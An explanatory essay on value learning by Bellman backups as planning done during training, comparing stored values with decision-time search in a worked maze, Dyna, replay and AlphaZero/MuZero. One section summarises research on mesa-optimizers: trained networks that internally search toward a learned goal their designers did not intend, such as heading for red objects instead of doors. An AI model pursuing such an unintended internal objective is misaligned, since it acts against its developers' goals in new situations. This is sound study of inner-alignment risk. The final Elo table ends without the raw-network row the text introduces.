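# Value learning by Bellman backups as search done during training

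## Planning, stored values and the two optimizers in machine learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards, numbers that score the outcomes of its behavior. The program can find a good action by searching ahead when it has to act, working out what each option would lead to, or by looking up an evaluation it computed during training. A classical chess engine uses most of its computation to search ahead. A program with a complete table of how good each action is in each situation only has to find the largest entry for its current situation.

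A common way to train these programs is to repeatedly revise their estimate of each situation's value, using the estimates for the situations that follow it. These revisions are called Bellman backups, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Together with a procedure called policy iteration, they arguably amount to planning done in advance, with the result stored in the weights of a neural network. This would be of practical interest because looking up a stored result takes less computation than searching for it. It also bears on a worry in AI safety that training may produce a network that runs its own search toward a goal its makers did not choose. A network that already stores the results of planning might have little use for such a search, but it might also store those results in the form of a search.

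### Values and the Bellman equation

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describe the setting as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future (in chess, roughly, the position on the board). The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

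The agent tries to maximize the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less. This sum is the return:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

$R_1$ is the next reward, $R_2$ is the one after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. The tenth reward is multiplied by about 0.39 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and only the next reward counts when $\gamma = 0$.

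Rewards can be sparse. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every position before the end, so the immediate reward doesn't help it choose its twelfth move. A value function can guide that choice because it accounts for later rewards. $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows its policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy.

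Values depend on the policy as well as on the rewards. Sutton and Barto show this with a grid of twenty-five squares, in which any move out of one special square gives a reward of 10 and puts the agent four squares below. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent moves at random, the landing square has a value of −1.3, because the agent will probably hit the edge a few times, and the special square has a value of 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8. An agent with the best policy walks straight back up to get another 10, so the landing square has a value of 16.0 and the special square 24.4.

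The arithmetic in both cases has the same shape: the reward now, plus the discounted value of the place where the agent ends up. For the best possible policy, this gives the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V^*(s')\,\bigr]$$

$V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy, and $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability of getting next state $s'$ and reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The sum averages over the possible next states and rewards, and $\max_a$ picks the action with the best average. Each state has one such equation, and if the number of states is finite and $\gamma$ is below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies them all.

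The version for actions moves the maximum inside:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

An agent with $V^*$ still needs to look one step ahead to find the best action. With $Q^*$, it can choose that action without looking ahead or knowing how its environment works.

### Backups, bootstrapping and policy iteration

A program can find the values that satisfy the equation by starting with arbitrary values and updating them repeatedly. In each update, it computes the right-hand side for some state from the current estimates and overwrites that state's value with the result. This update is called a Bellman backup, and the name fits because information travels backward, from a state to the states that lead to it. In the grid, the payoff of 10 first raises the value of the special square, then the values of its neighbors on the next pass,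 and then the values of their neighbors. Enough passes over all the states bring the values as close to $V^*$ as desired.

A backup computes one estimate from another. Sutton and Barto call this bootstrapping and contrast it with waiting for the full return. In their example, a commuter leaves the office expecting a thirty-minute drive, but twenty-five minutes later is stuck in a jam and expects the rest to take another twenty-five. A learner that bootstraps immediately moves the original estimate from thirty minutes toward fifty, because the new estimate is already better evidence than the old one. Waiting for the full return would delay this correction until the commuter got home.

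Bootstrapping also works for an agent that does not know the probabilities $p$ and has only its own experience to go on. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, makes this change after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and the new target, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap each update closes. Sutton and Barto describe this kind of learning, called bootstrapping, as learning "a guess from a guess." For a table of values, the guesses do become correct, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. When Sutton and Barto's book came out, nobody had proved that bootstrapping learns faster than waiting for the outcome, but in practice it usually does on tasks that involve chance.

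Policy iteration uses values to improve behavior. The program first evaluates its current policy by applying backups until the values settle. It then improves the policy by switching in each state to the action with the highest value, and evaluates again. A theorem guarantees that this never makes the policy worse. If taking an action once and then returning to the old policy is better than following the old policy throughout, then taking that action every time is at least as good as taking it once. When an improvement step changes nothing, the values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and the policy is optimal.

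Alternating between policy evaluation and policy improvement can find an optimal policy very quickly on small problems. Sutton and Barto use a four-by-four grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches one of two goal squares in opposite corners. Under a random policy, the values of the other fourteen squares range from −14 beside the goals to −22 in the remaining two corners. After one round of evaluation and improvement, the agent moves to the neighbor with the highest value and reaches a goal from any square in at most three moves, which is optimal. Four actions in each of fourteen squares allow about 268 million deterministic policies, and the procedure finds an optimal one without enumerating them. Neither step has to run to completion before the other begins. Nearly all reinforcement learning methods alternate between the two in some form, often after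 a single backup.

### From a table to a network

Tables are practical only for small problems. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto remark that one pass over them, at a million backups a second, would take over a thousand years. (At that rate it would take about three million.) A neural network therefore replaces the table. It takes a description of the state and computes an estimate $\hat v(s, w)$, where $w$ stands for the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. Other networks output action values or the policy itself.

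The backup survives this change almost intact. It still produces a target for the state, $u = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s', w)$, but the program can no longer write $u$ into an entry. It nudges all the weights a little in the direction that brings the network's output closer to $u$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl[\,u - \hat v(s,w)\,\bigr]\,\nabla \hat v(s,w)$$

The last factor, the gradient, records how much the output would change with each weight.

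There are far fewer weights than states, so an update for one state changes the estimates for many others. This is how a network can have a sensible value for a position that never came up in training. It is also why the stored values are never all correct. Making some estimates more accurate tends to make others less accurate, and training favors the states that come up often. Sutton and Barto say that TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's expert-level backgammon program, may well play badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, ones that never arise against strong opponents. Bootstrapping adds another difficulty, because the target $u$ depends on the weights that the update is changing. The update treats $u$ as fixed, and the guarantees that hold for tables no longer hold in general.

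### Planning in the background and at decision time

A chess program that has minutes for each move can start planning once it reaches the position. It builds a tree of possible continuations, estimates the values of the positions at the tips, carries those values back to the root, plays the best move and discards the rest. Sutton and Barto call this decision-time planning. Background planning happens earlier and improves a stored policy or value function for many states at once, so choosing an action later takes only a moment. The two methods work well together. TD-Gammon learned its values over many games against itself and still searched a few moves ahead during play, and deeper searches gave better moves.

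Whether learning by backups counts as planning depends partly on the definition. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, an early draft of the textbook's chapter on the subject, limits the word to computation that uses a model, meaning anything the agent can use to predict how its environment will respond. By that standard, Q-learning from raw experience is not planning. But the chapter also argues that learning and planning use nearly all the same methods and differ in whether the experience comes from the real environment or a simulated one. In its example, Dyna-Q, the agent applies the Q-learning update to each real step, then applies the same update to a batch of transitions recalled from its model. It would be odd to call only the second use of the update planning. A looser definition, which suits networks better, is that background planning includes any computation that improves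 stored values or policies for states the agent has not yet encountered.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws a similar line in more general terms. Direct optimization, in his definition, happens when a system meets a new situation and computes the best response to it on the fly, as a tree search does. Amortized optimization learns a function from a collection of situations and good solutions, and then handles a new situation by evaluating that function. The word comes from accounting: training pays a large cost once and spreads it over all the cheap answers that follow. Millidge states the contrast for statistical inference, but it carries over easily. If $L(y; x)$ measures how bad answer $y$ is in situation $x$, a direct optimizer computes

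$$y^* = \arg\min_y L(y; x)$$

afresh for every $x$. An amortized optimizer does its minimizing over the parameters $\phi$ of a function $f_\phi$, so as to make $f_\phi(x)$ match known good answers on average across the whole collection. Faced with a new $x$, it just returns $f_\phi(x)$.

Reinforcement learning does not start with a dataset of good answers. Millidge points out that the Bellman update has to make up for this by constructing training targets from rewards and the network's own estimates. He therefore classifies Q-learning as amortized optimization and tree search as direct optimization, and he expects the two to differ in safety. But this classification describes how a system gets its answers as viewed from the outside, and it leaves open what $f_\phi$ computes internally. For some problems, the best function to learn might itself carry out a search.

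### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines that possibility and supplied most of the vocabulary for discussing it. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system." Training fits this description, since it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below," and the objective it uses to score its options is its mesa-objective.

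Programmers write the base objective, while the mesa-objective is whatever the base optimizer happened to find that worked well in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Searching for plans that end at a door and searching for plans that end at something red would work equally well in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent searching for red things would navigate skillfully to the furniture instead of a door.

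Determining whether a system is an optimizer requires looking at how it works inside, because behavior alone does not settle the question. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for anything; its designer did the optimizing. Similarly, an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze might be computing routes, or it might be looking up values stored during training.

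The definition is unclear about agents that choose by comparing stored values. An agent that takes the largest of four stored Q-values does, read literally, look through a set of options and score them. But that comparison is trivial, and the hard part, finding out what each action leads to, took place in training. A network would be doing internal search in a more interesting sense if it worked out the consequences of several options in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from each input, before choosing one. Value learning does not rule this out. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a Q-learning agent whose designers built a tree search into the calculation of its Q-values, and suggest that an ordinary Q-learning network with enough capacity could learn something similar without having it built in.

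They worry about systems that push consistently toward an unsafe goal. They assume that search is enough to make a system behave this way, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. So a network would not be safe just because it doesn't search.

Two questions remain to be tested in actual systems. Do backups during training replace the search that would otherwise be needed at decision time? If so, does the trained network need to search less, or does training sometimes store its results by producing a network that searches?

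## A maze solved once by backups and each time by search

The maze is a four-by-four grid with the goal in the top left corner. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the edge leaves it where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Every other move gives 0, and the discount is 0.9. The opposite corner is six moves from the goal. The maze is small enough to solve on paper, first with backups made before the agent sets out and then with a new search at every move, and to count how much computation each method takes.

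Start with a value of 0 everywhere. A sweep makes one backup for each of the fifteen ordinary squares, using the values that the neighbors had before the sweep began. The first sweep changes only the two squares beside the goal, because only they have a move that earns anything. In the second sweep, the three squares two moves away find a neighbor worth 1 and get a value of 0.9. After that the values spread outward by one move per sweep:

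| After sweep | 1 move from goal | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves | 5 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

A seventh sweep changes no values. The far corner's final value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, because the reward comes on the sixth move and the agent discounts it five times. An agent that picks the move with the highest reward plus discounted value now takes a shortest route to the goal from any square, without planning a route.

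### Sweeps and search depth

After three sweeps, a square has a value above 0 exactly when the goal is within three moves. The agent could have learned the same thing by simulating every sequence of three moves from that square. This equivalence also holds beyond the grid. If $V_k(s)$ is the value of state $s$ after $k$ sweeps that started from zero, then it equals the best expected return that any plan can collect in the first $k$ steps from $s$.

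The proof is by induction. With no steps left, the best return is 0, which is also the starting value. Now suppose the claim holds for $k-1$ steps. A plan for $k$ steps consists of a first action $a$ and, for each state $s'$ where that action might lead, a plan for the remaining $k-1$ steps. The agent can choose the rest of the plan separately for each $s'$, and by assumption the best it can collect from there is $V_{k-1}(s')$. The best return over $k$ steps is therefore

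$$\max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V_{k-1}(s')\,\bigr]$$

which is exactly what the $k$-th sweep computes for $s$.

Replacing $V_{k-1}$ in this formula by its own definition, and continuing down to $V_0$, gives $k$ nested maximums. An exhaustive tree search of depth $k$ does the same calculation, working from the tips of the tree back to the root. The search gets the answer for one state, and $k$ sweeps get it for every state at once. (The proof needs each sweep to use only the values from the sweep before. A program that overwrites values as it goes can get further in one sweep.)

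The sweeps can start from any set of values. $k$ sweeps then match a search of depth $k$ that uses those values to score the positions at its tips, as a chess engine does with its evaluation function. So a search of depth $m$ on top of $k$ sweeps gives the same value at the root as $k+m$ sweeps would. After four sweeps of the grid, for instance, the far corner still has a value of 0, but an agent there that looks two moves ahead finds squares worth 0.73, discounts that twice and gets the correct 0.59. With a table and a correct model, each extra level of search is exactly equivalent to one more sweep. When a network only approximates the values, errors can build up.

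### What each method costs

One action evaluation means computing $r + \gamma V(s')$ for one action in one square. A sweep evaluates four actions in each of fifteen squares, for a total of 60 evaluations, so six sweeps take 360.

The simplest search tries every sequence of moves. From the far corner there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves, and building the whole tree takes 5,460 evaluations. Only 20 of those sequences end at the goal. Nearly all the work is repetition, since the 4,096 sequences end on just sixteen squares and the search evaluates each arrival separately. The six sweeps together take a fifteenth as many evaluations as this one search, because a backup computes a square's value once for all the paths that pass through it.

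A better search remembers where it has been. Breadth-first search looks at all the squares one move away, then two moves away and so on, and never expands the same square twice. It needs at most 60 evaluations per decision. Suppose that the agent searches again before every move, at the full 60 each time. The stored values cost 360 once, plus 4 evaluations per decision to compare the available moves. After $n$ decisions, storing is cheaper if

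$$360 + 4n < 60n, \quad\text{or}\quad n > 360/56 \approx 6.4$$

so it pays off from the seventh decision. A trip from the far corner takes six, and the table has earned back its cost by the first move of the second trip.

The number seven has little significance. Searches that begin near the goal stop early, so 60 overstates the work they take. Nothing in this maze is random, so the agent could also search once per trip and keep the whole route. The sweeps are wasteful too, since most of the backups in each one change nothing. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* recommends working backward from states whose values have just changed. A program that starts beside the goal and moves outward, overwriting values as it goes, gets every square right in a single sweep of 60 backups, so its table takes less total computation than repeated search from the second decision onward.

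Storing the values saves computation overall after $B/(c-\ell)$ decisions, where $B$ is the computation needed to produce the values, $c$ the computation for one search and $\ell$ the computation for one lookup. With plain sweeps in a larger maze, $B$ is roughly $c$ times the number of moves in the shortest route from the farthest square. Storing therefore starts to save computation after about one trip along that route, however many squares the maze has.

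This assumes that the agent keeps using the same table. A sweep also computes values that the agent doesn't use, since a shortest trip from the far corner passes through only six of the fifteen ordinary squares. The waste is trivial in this maze but would be overwhelming in chess, where almost none of the possible positions will ever come up in a game. A search can skip positions that can't follow from the current one. Storing values is useful in such a game only if what the program works out for one position also helps it with many others.

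### Moving the goal

If the goal moves to the far corner, the stored values rise toward the wrong end of the grid. The four squares halfway between the two corners keep correct values, but the agent still moves the wrong way from them. An agent that relies on stored action values will walk away from the new goal even from an adjacent square. Correcting the table takes five more sweeps, or 300 evaluations, starting from the old values, and six sweeps starting from zero. A search that has the new goal finds a correct first move in at most 60 evaluations. If the goal moved every three or four decisions, searching at each decision would take fewer evaluations than rebuilding the table.

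This advantage depends on updating the search's model with the goal's new location. Otherwise, the search will lead to the old corner, just as the table does.

A table can also adapt at once when the goal moves, if the state includes the goal's position. Computing a separate set of values for each of the four corners takes 1,440 evaluations, which is fewer than searching each time would take after 26 decisions. When the goal moves, the agent reads a different part of the table. An observer who saw it turn around immediately might well conclude that it had searched for a new route. A network that receives the goal as part of its input could have learned something similar, so turning around quickly is not enough to show that it searches.

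### Dyna

The idea of planning in the background and storing the results goes back to papers from around 1990 by Richard Sutton, who later co-wrote the textbook. A backup looks only one step ahead, but as Sutton pointed out in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, a long series of such shallow searches ends in "the same result as an arbitrarily deep conventional search." He called this relaxation planning.

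A quick, reactive policy can then choose the actions while planning continues in the background. *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1991) argued that the actions would eventually be optimal "no matter how extensive a search is required." That guarantee applied to tables; larger tasks would need learning methods that generalize from examples, and Sutton considered the abilities of those methods a significant limitation. His *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) described one role of learning as "compiling planning results," which is close to what people now call amortization.

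Dyna-Q is the member of the Dyna family of designs built on Q-learning. Its model records the reward and next state that followed each action the agent has tried. After each real move, the agent makes the usual Q-learning update, adds the outcome to the model, and then makes $n$ planning updates, each for a randomly chosen state it has visited and an action it has tried there. With $n = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* compares several values of $n$ in a maze of 47 squares, where every agent needed about 1,700 steps to reach the goal for the first time. The agent without planning took about 25 trips to become nearly optimal, while the agent with five planning updates per real step took about five trips and the agent with fifty took three. The difference appeared during the second trip. Both kinds of agent had learned only the last move before the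 goal from the first trip. While the planning agent was still near the start, its updates spread that value backward through the maze, and by the end of the second trip its policy reached almost back to the start.

Sutton also tested what happens when the maze changes, using ten planning updates per real step. In one experiment, a short path to the goal closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened elsewhere. Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 more steps. An earlier version of Dyna, which kept a separate policy alongside its values, received almost no reward after the change.

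In the other experiment, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps and the old path stayed open. Plain Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. Its model contained no shortcut, so more planning made it less likely to look for one. Sutton's remedy, Dyna-Q+, gives each action a bonus that grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried it. The planning updates spread this bonus backward just as they spread rewards, so the agent will cross the maze to check a part of its model that it hasn't tested recently. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, though the checking reduced its reward slightly during the first 3,000 steps, when there was nothing new to find.

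Storing values causes only part of these delays. An agent that searched at every move with the same outdated model would also have headed for the blocked path and missed the shortcut. Storage does add its own delay, because after the model is corrected, the backups still have to carry the correction to the rest of the maze. Sutton did not measure the two delays separately.

### Q-learning and replay

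Plain Q-learning has no model, but its update is still a backup. It uses only the outcome that actually followed an action, while a full backup averages over all the possible ones. Over many visits, each outcome occurs about in proportion to its probability, so the small adjustments do the averaging. In the grid, nothing is random and each action has only one outcome, so an update with a step size of 1 gives exactly the number that a full backup would give for that action. The world takes the place of the model, but the agent can only sample outcomes from the square it is standing on, and each sample requires a real move.

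That makes planning slow. Suppose a Q-learner's values all start at 0 and every trip begins in the far corner. The first trip gives a value only to the last move, and each later trip can carry value back by at most one more move. The first move out of the corner therefore has no value until the sixth trip at the earliest. If the agent instead recorded its first trip and replayed it from the last move to the first, a single pass would give that first move a value. Reusing stored transitions is called experience replay, and it works in any order, though usually less efficiently than in reverse.

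In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) of DeepMind define planning as using extra computation, without new data, to improve an agent's predictions or behavior. By this definition, updating on a replayed transition is planning, while the same update on a new transition is learning. They also argue that a replay memory is almost a model. Given a state and action that the agent has experienced, it returns what followed, as an accurate deterministic model would. DQN, the Q-learning agent that learned to play Atari video games, therefore fits the same scheme as Dyna. It takes four real steps, then updates its network on 32 transitions drawn from memory.

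If replay is equivalent to a perfect model of the transitions the agent has seen, an imperfect learned model should not do better when the agent uses it only to replace those transitions. In a small maze, van Hasselt and colleagues found that a replaying agent and a Dyna-Q agent with a learned network model improved at similar rates as they made more updates per real step. They then compared SimPLe, an Atari agent that trained its policy entirely inside a learned model of the games, with Rainbow, a version of DQN that they adjusted to learn from little data. SimPLe had used about 100,000 real interactions per game and 15.2 million simulated ones. The adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions. By 100,000 its score was roughly 25% higher, and it had replayed only 3.2 million transitions. It scored higher than SimPLe in 17 of 26 games. The researchers had also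 changed a few settings besides replay frequency, so more frequent replay may not account for the whole gain over the original Rainbow.

Replay only records what happened, so it lacks the outcomes of actions the agent didn't take, and in a rich environment it will rarely contain the agent's exact current state. Searching ahead from that state requires both kinds of information, so it needs an actual model. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this kind of search in a grid of four connected rooms. The agent learned Q-values in the usual way, but chose its moves by searching to a fixed depth in a learned model and using the Q-values of the states where the search ended. It reached the goal in fewer steps when it searched deeper.

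They suggest that model errors may do less harm here than in background planning, because the agent uses the model only to pick a move and never updates its values from imagined transitions. If the model predicts a shortcut that isn't there, the agent walks over, finds a wall, and gets the experience it needs to correct the model.

### Comparing the two kinds of planning

Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches when the model may be wrong, starting with the tabular case. Their decision-time planner simulated many episodes from the current state, choosing at random after the first move, and then picked the first move with the best average result. This is one round of policy iteration at the current state only. Their background planner was a variant of Dyna-Q that ran backups until its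 values converged, which makes its policy optimal for its model.

They proved that if both planners use the same model, and the model ranks their two policies in the right order, the background planner does at least as well in the real environment. If the ranking is wrong, the decision-time planner does at least as well. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows mostly from the definitions of a good and a bad model. It illustrates that a planner that optimizes more thoroughly against a model can lose more performance when the model is misleading.

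A small gridworld showed the same pattern. Alver and Precup built ten models by hand, moving the goal step by step from a badly wrong place to the right one. The decision-time planner did better with the five worst models, and the background planner did better with the five best. When the planners learned their models from experience, the decision-time planner did better at first and then fell behind. The same happened after the researchers moved the goal.

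With neural networks, the advantage shifted to the decision-time planner. It now searched a few steps ahead in a learned model and scored the states it reached with a value network trained by replaying real experience. The background planner trained its value network partly or entirely on transitions generated by the learned model. In a set of small navigation tasks, the decision-time planner did as well or better. The background planner did worse the more simulated transitions it trained on, and when it trained only on those, it sometimes never reached the best possible performance. On test tasks that looked different from the training tasks, the decision-time planner was clearly ahead at every level of difficulty. It could improve on its stored policy during the test, while the background planner needed more experience before it could change its policy.

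The searching agent also relied on stored values, which weakens the evidence for search over storage. It learned those values from replay, which van Hasselt and colleagues would count as planning. So the experiment compared stored values plus a short search with stored values trained on unreliable data. The equivalence between sweeps and depth suggests the combination would do well, since the search adds a few more backups where the agent needs them. Alver and Precup also compared only the reward the agents collected, not how long each took to choose a move, so their results don't address the break-even question.

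### Replanning at rest

People, too, may adapt to a change without searching when they choose. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 24 volunteers who played a thief looking for money. A choice at a first picture led to one of two other pictures, where a second choice paid out. After the volunteers had learned the best route, they saw only the second-stage pictures for a while, and in half of the rounds the payoffs there changed so that the other first choice became better. When they returned to the first picture, they tended to switch correctly, although they had never experienced the new payoffs from that starting point. They could have worked out the switch beforehand, during three thirty-second rests. The researchers looked for brain activity during those rests that matched the first picture's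 category (a face or a scene). In the rounds where switching was correct, volunteers who showed more of this activity later switched more, with a rank correlation of 0.54. In rounds where switching would have been a mistake, the correlation was −0.13, indistinguishable from zero. This is a correlation in a small group, and the volunteers may also have done some of the work at the moment of choice.

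*The roles of online and offline replay in planning* (2020) reports that people in its experiment who rested after learning of a change in rewards replayed the moves they later chose.

One way to separate the two explanations is to leave the agent no time for offline replay. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) points out that enough Dyna-style replay can match the effect of planning with a model after rewards change. With too little time for replay, or in a truly new situation, such an agent does no better than plain Q-learning. A trained network with fixed weights never gets this replay, because no backup can change its weights between the goal moving and its next decision. If it still adapts, either its stored values already covered the new case or it computed a new answer in its activations.

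## AlphaZero and MuZero: networks trained on the results of search

Each backup in Q-learning or Dyna looks one step ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero (2017–2019) run a tree search for every move of their training games and train a network to predict what the search will recommend. They normally search during matches too, but the search is separate from the network, so researchers can turn it off after training and measure how well the network plays without it.

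The network has to generalize from the positions the program has searched, because there are too many to search them all. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, estimates that chess has about 10⁴⁷ states and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, about 10⁷¹.

### How the search uses the network

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, starting with random weights and playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network with two outputs. For a position $s$, it gives a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move.

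Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to build a tree of continuations, one position at a time. For every move in the tree it keeps the network's probability $P$, the number of visits $N$, and the average evaluation $Q$ of the positions it has reached through that move. One simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest $Q + U$, until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree.
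2. The network evaluates the new position once, which gives a value $v$ and probabilities for the moves that lead on from it.
3. The search carries $v$ back along the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average.

The term $U$ makes the search try moves it has neglected:

$$U = \frac{c\,P\,\sqrt{T}}{1 + N}$$

$T$ is the total number of visits to all the moves available in the same position, and the constant $c$ sets the amount of exploration. $U$ is large for a move that the network considers likely and the search has hardly visited. It shrinks as the visits accumulate, and then $Q$ mostly decides. ("Monte Carlo" refers to older programs, which evaluated a position by playing it out at random to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero asks its network instead.)

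The third step resembles a Bellman backup, except that $Q$ averages the values of all the positions the search evaluated below a move, including those reached by bad replies. As the search concentrates its visits on better moves, this average approaches the value of the best line.

### From visit counts to weights

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds for each training move, then chose the move according to the visit counts. The proportions of visits, $\pi(a)$, were also the training target for the network's move probabilities.

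Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The search tries the first move, finds that it loses a group of stones several moves later, and puts most of its remaining simulations into the second move. The final visits are split 20%, 75% and 5%. Training then pushes the network's probabilities toward 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, so that in similar positions it will give the second move the highest probability before any search.

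When the game ends, every position in it gets a label $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then minimizes

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + c'\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate toward the result of the game. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. In the example, it falls from 1.39 to 0.69 if the network learns the target exactly. The last term, scaled by a small constant $c'$, keeps the weights $w$ from growing large. The updated network guides the searches in the next batch of games, and those searches supply new targets.

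AlphaGo Zero's training is a form of policy iteration in which tree search is the improvement step. The search starts from the network's move probabilities and usually returns probabilities that favor much stronger moves. The evaluation step consists of playing games with the search and recording who wins. Alver and Precup describe a deeper search as coming closer to running policy iteration to convergence at the current state. AlphaGo Zero also trains its network on the search results, so the improvement extends to states the search never visited.

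The search stays the same size throughout training, but it effectively looks further ahead, as the maze search did when it started from the values of earlier sweeps. In each round, the network's evaluation is trained on what the search finds several moves ahead, and the next round's search uses that updated evaluation. Earlier researchers had trained a network to imitate a tree search on Atari games, but, as Silver and colleagues point out, their search did not use the trained network, so it could not improve from one round to the next.

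Training a network on search results lacks policy iteration's guarantee of never making the policy worse, because a search guided by bad evaluations can recommend a worse move and the network only approximates its targets. As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate training games only if it won more than 55% of its games against the best one so far. AlphaZero, which uses the same method for chess, shogi and Go, dropped this test and continually updated a single network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero outperformed the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training. Most of the computation seems to have gone into search, since 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generated games by searching, while 64 chips of a newer generation trained the networks.

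### Final results and bootstrapped values

AlphaZero's value target is the final result of the game, with 0 for a draw. This target doesn't bootstrap, so the value update is not a Bellman backup. Only the policy target uses bootstrapping. The search evaluates leaf positions with the network's current value estimates, which influence how often it visits each move. AlphaZero then trains the policy on these visit counts and discards the $Q$ values that guided the search.

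MuZero does bootstrap when it plays Atari video games, where a game can last a long time and the points arrive along the way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the value target for time $t$ as

$$z_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

MuZero's value target is the discounted sum of the next $n$ observed rewards and the value $\nu$ that the tree search computed for the state $n$ steps later. With $n = 1$ this is an ordinary Bellman backup, and larger $n$ gives the multi-step version. The formula has no maximum over actions because it evaluates the policy MuZero followed, and the search is used to improve that policy. In board games, MuZero instead learns values from the final result, as AlphaZero does.

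MuZero isn't given the rules, so it also has to learn its own model. One part of the network turns the recent screens or board positions into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third part predicts move probabilities and a value from a hidden state. The tree search runs entirely on these hidden states. Training unrolls the model for five steps along moves that MuZero made, and at each step compares the predicted reward, move probabilities and value with the observed reward, the search's visit counts and the value target. A hidden state only has to support these predictions, so it doesn't need to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

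One version, MuZero Reanalyze, searches positions from old games again with the latest network to get fresh targets. Like experience replay, this is background planning, but it uses a tree search instead of a one-step backup. After 200 million frames per game, MuZero Reanalyze's median score over 57 Atari games was 731% of the level of human testers, against 431% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

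Schrittwieser and colleagues tested what search contributed to learning by replacing MuZero's training objective with Q-learning's and removing the search. On the game Ms. Pacman, the altered agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. They suspect that search gives a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets, which are noisy and biased. Even six simulations per move, fewer than the number of possible actions, were enough for MuZero to learn an effective policy.

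### Playing without the search

The AlphaGo Zero experiments included a player that used the raw network alone and always chose the move with the highest probability. The network came from a forty-day training run. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, and the programs that searched had five seconds per move:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
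| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion Fan Hui) | 3,144 |
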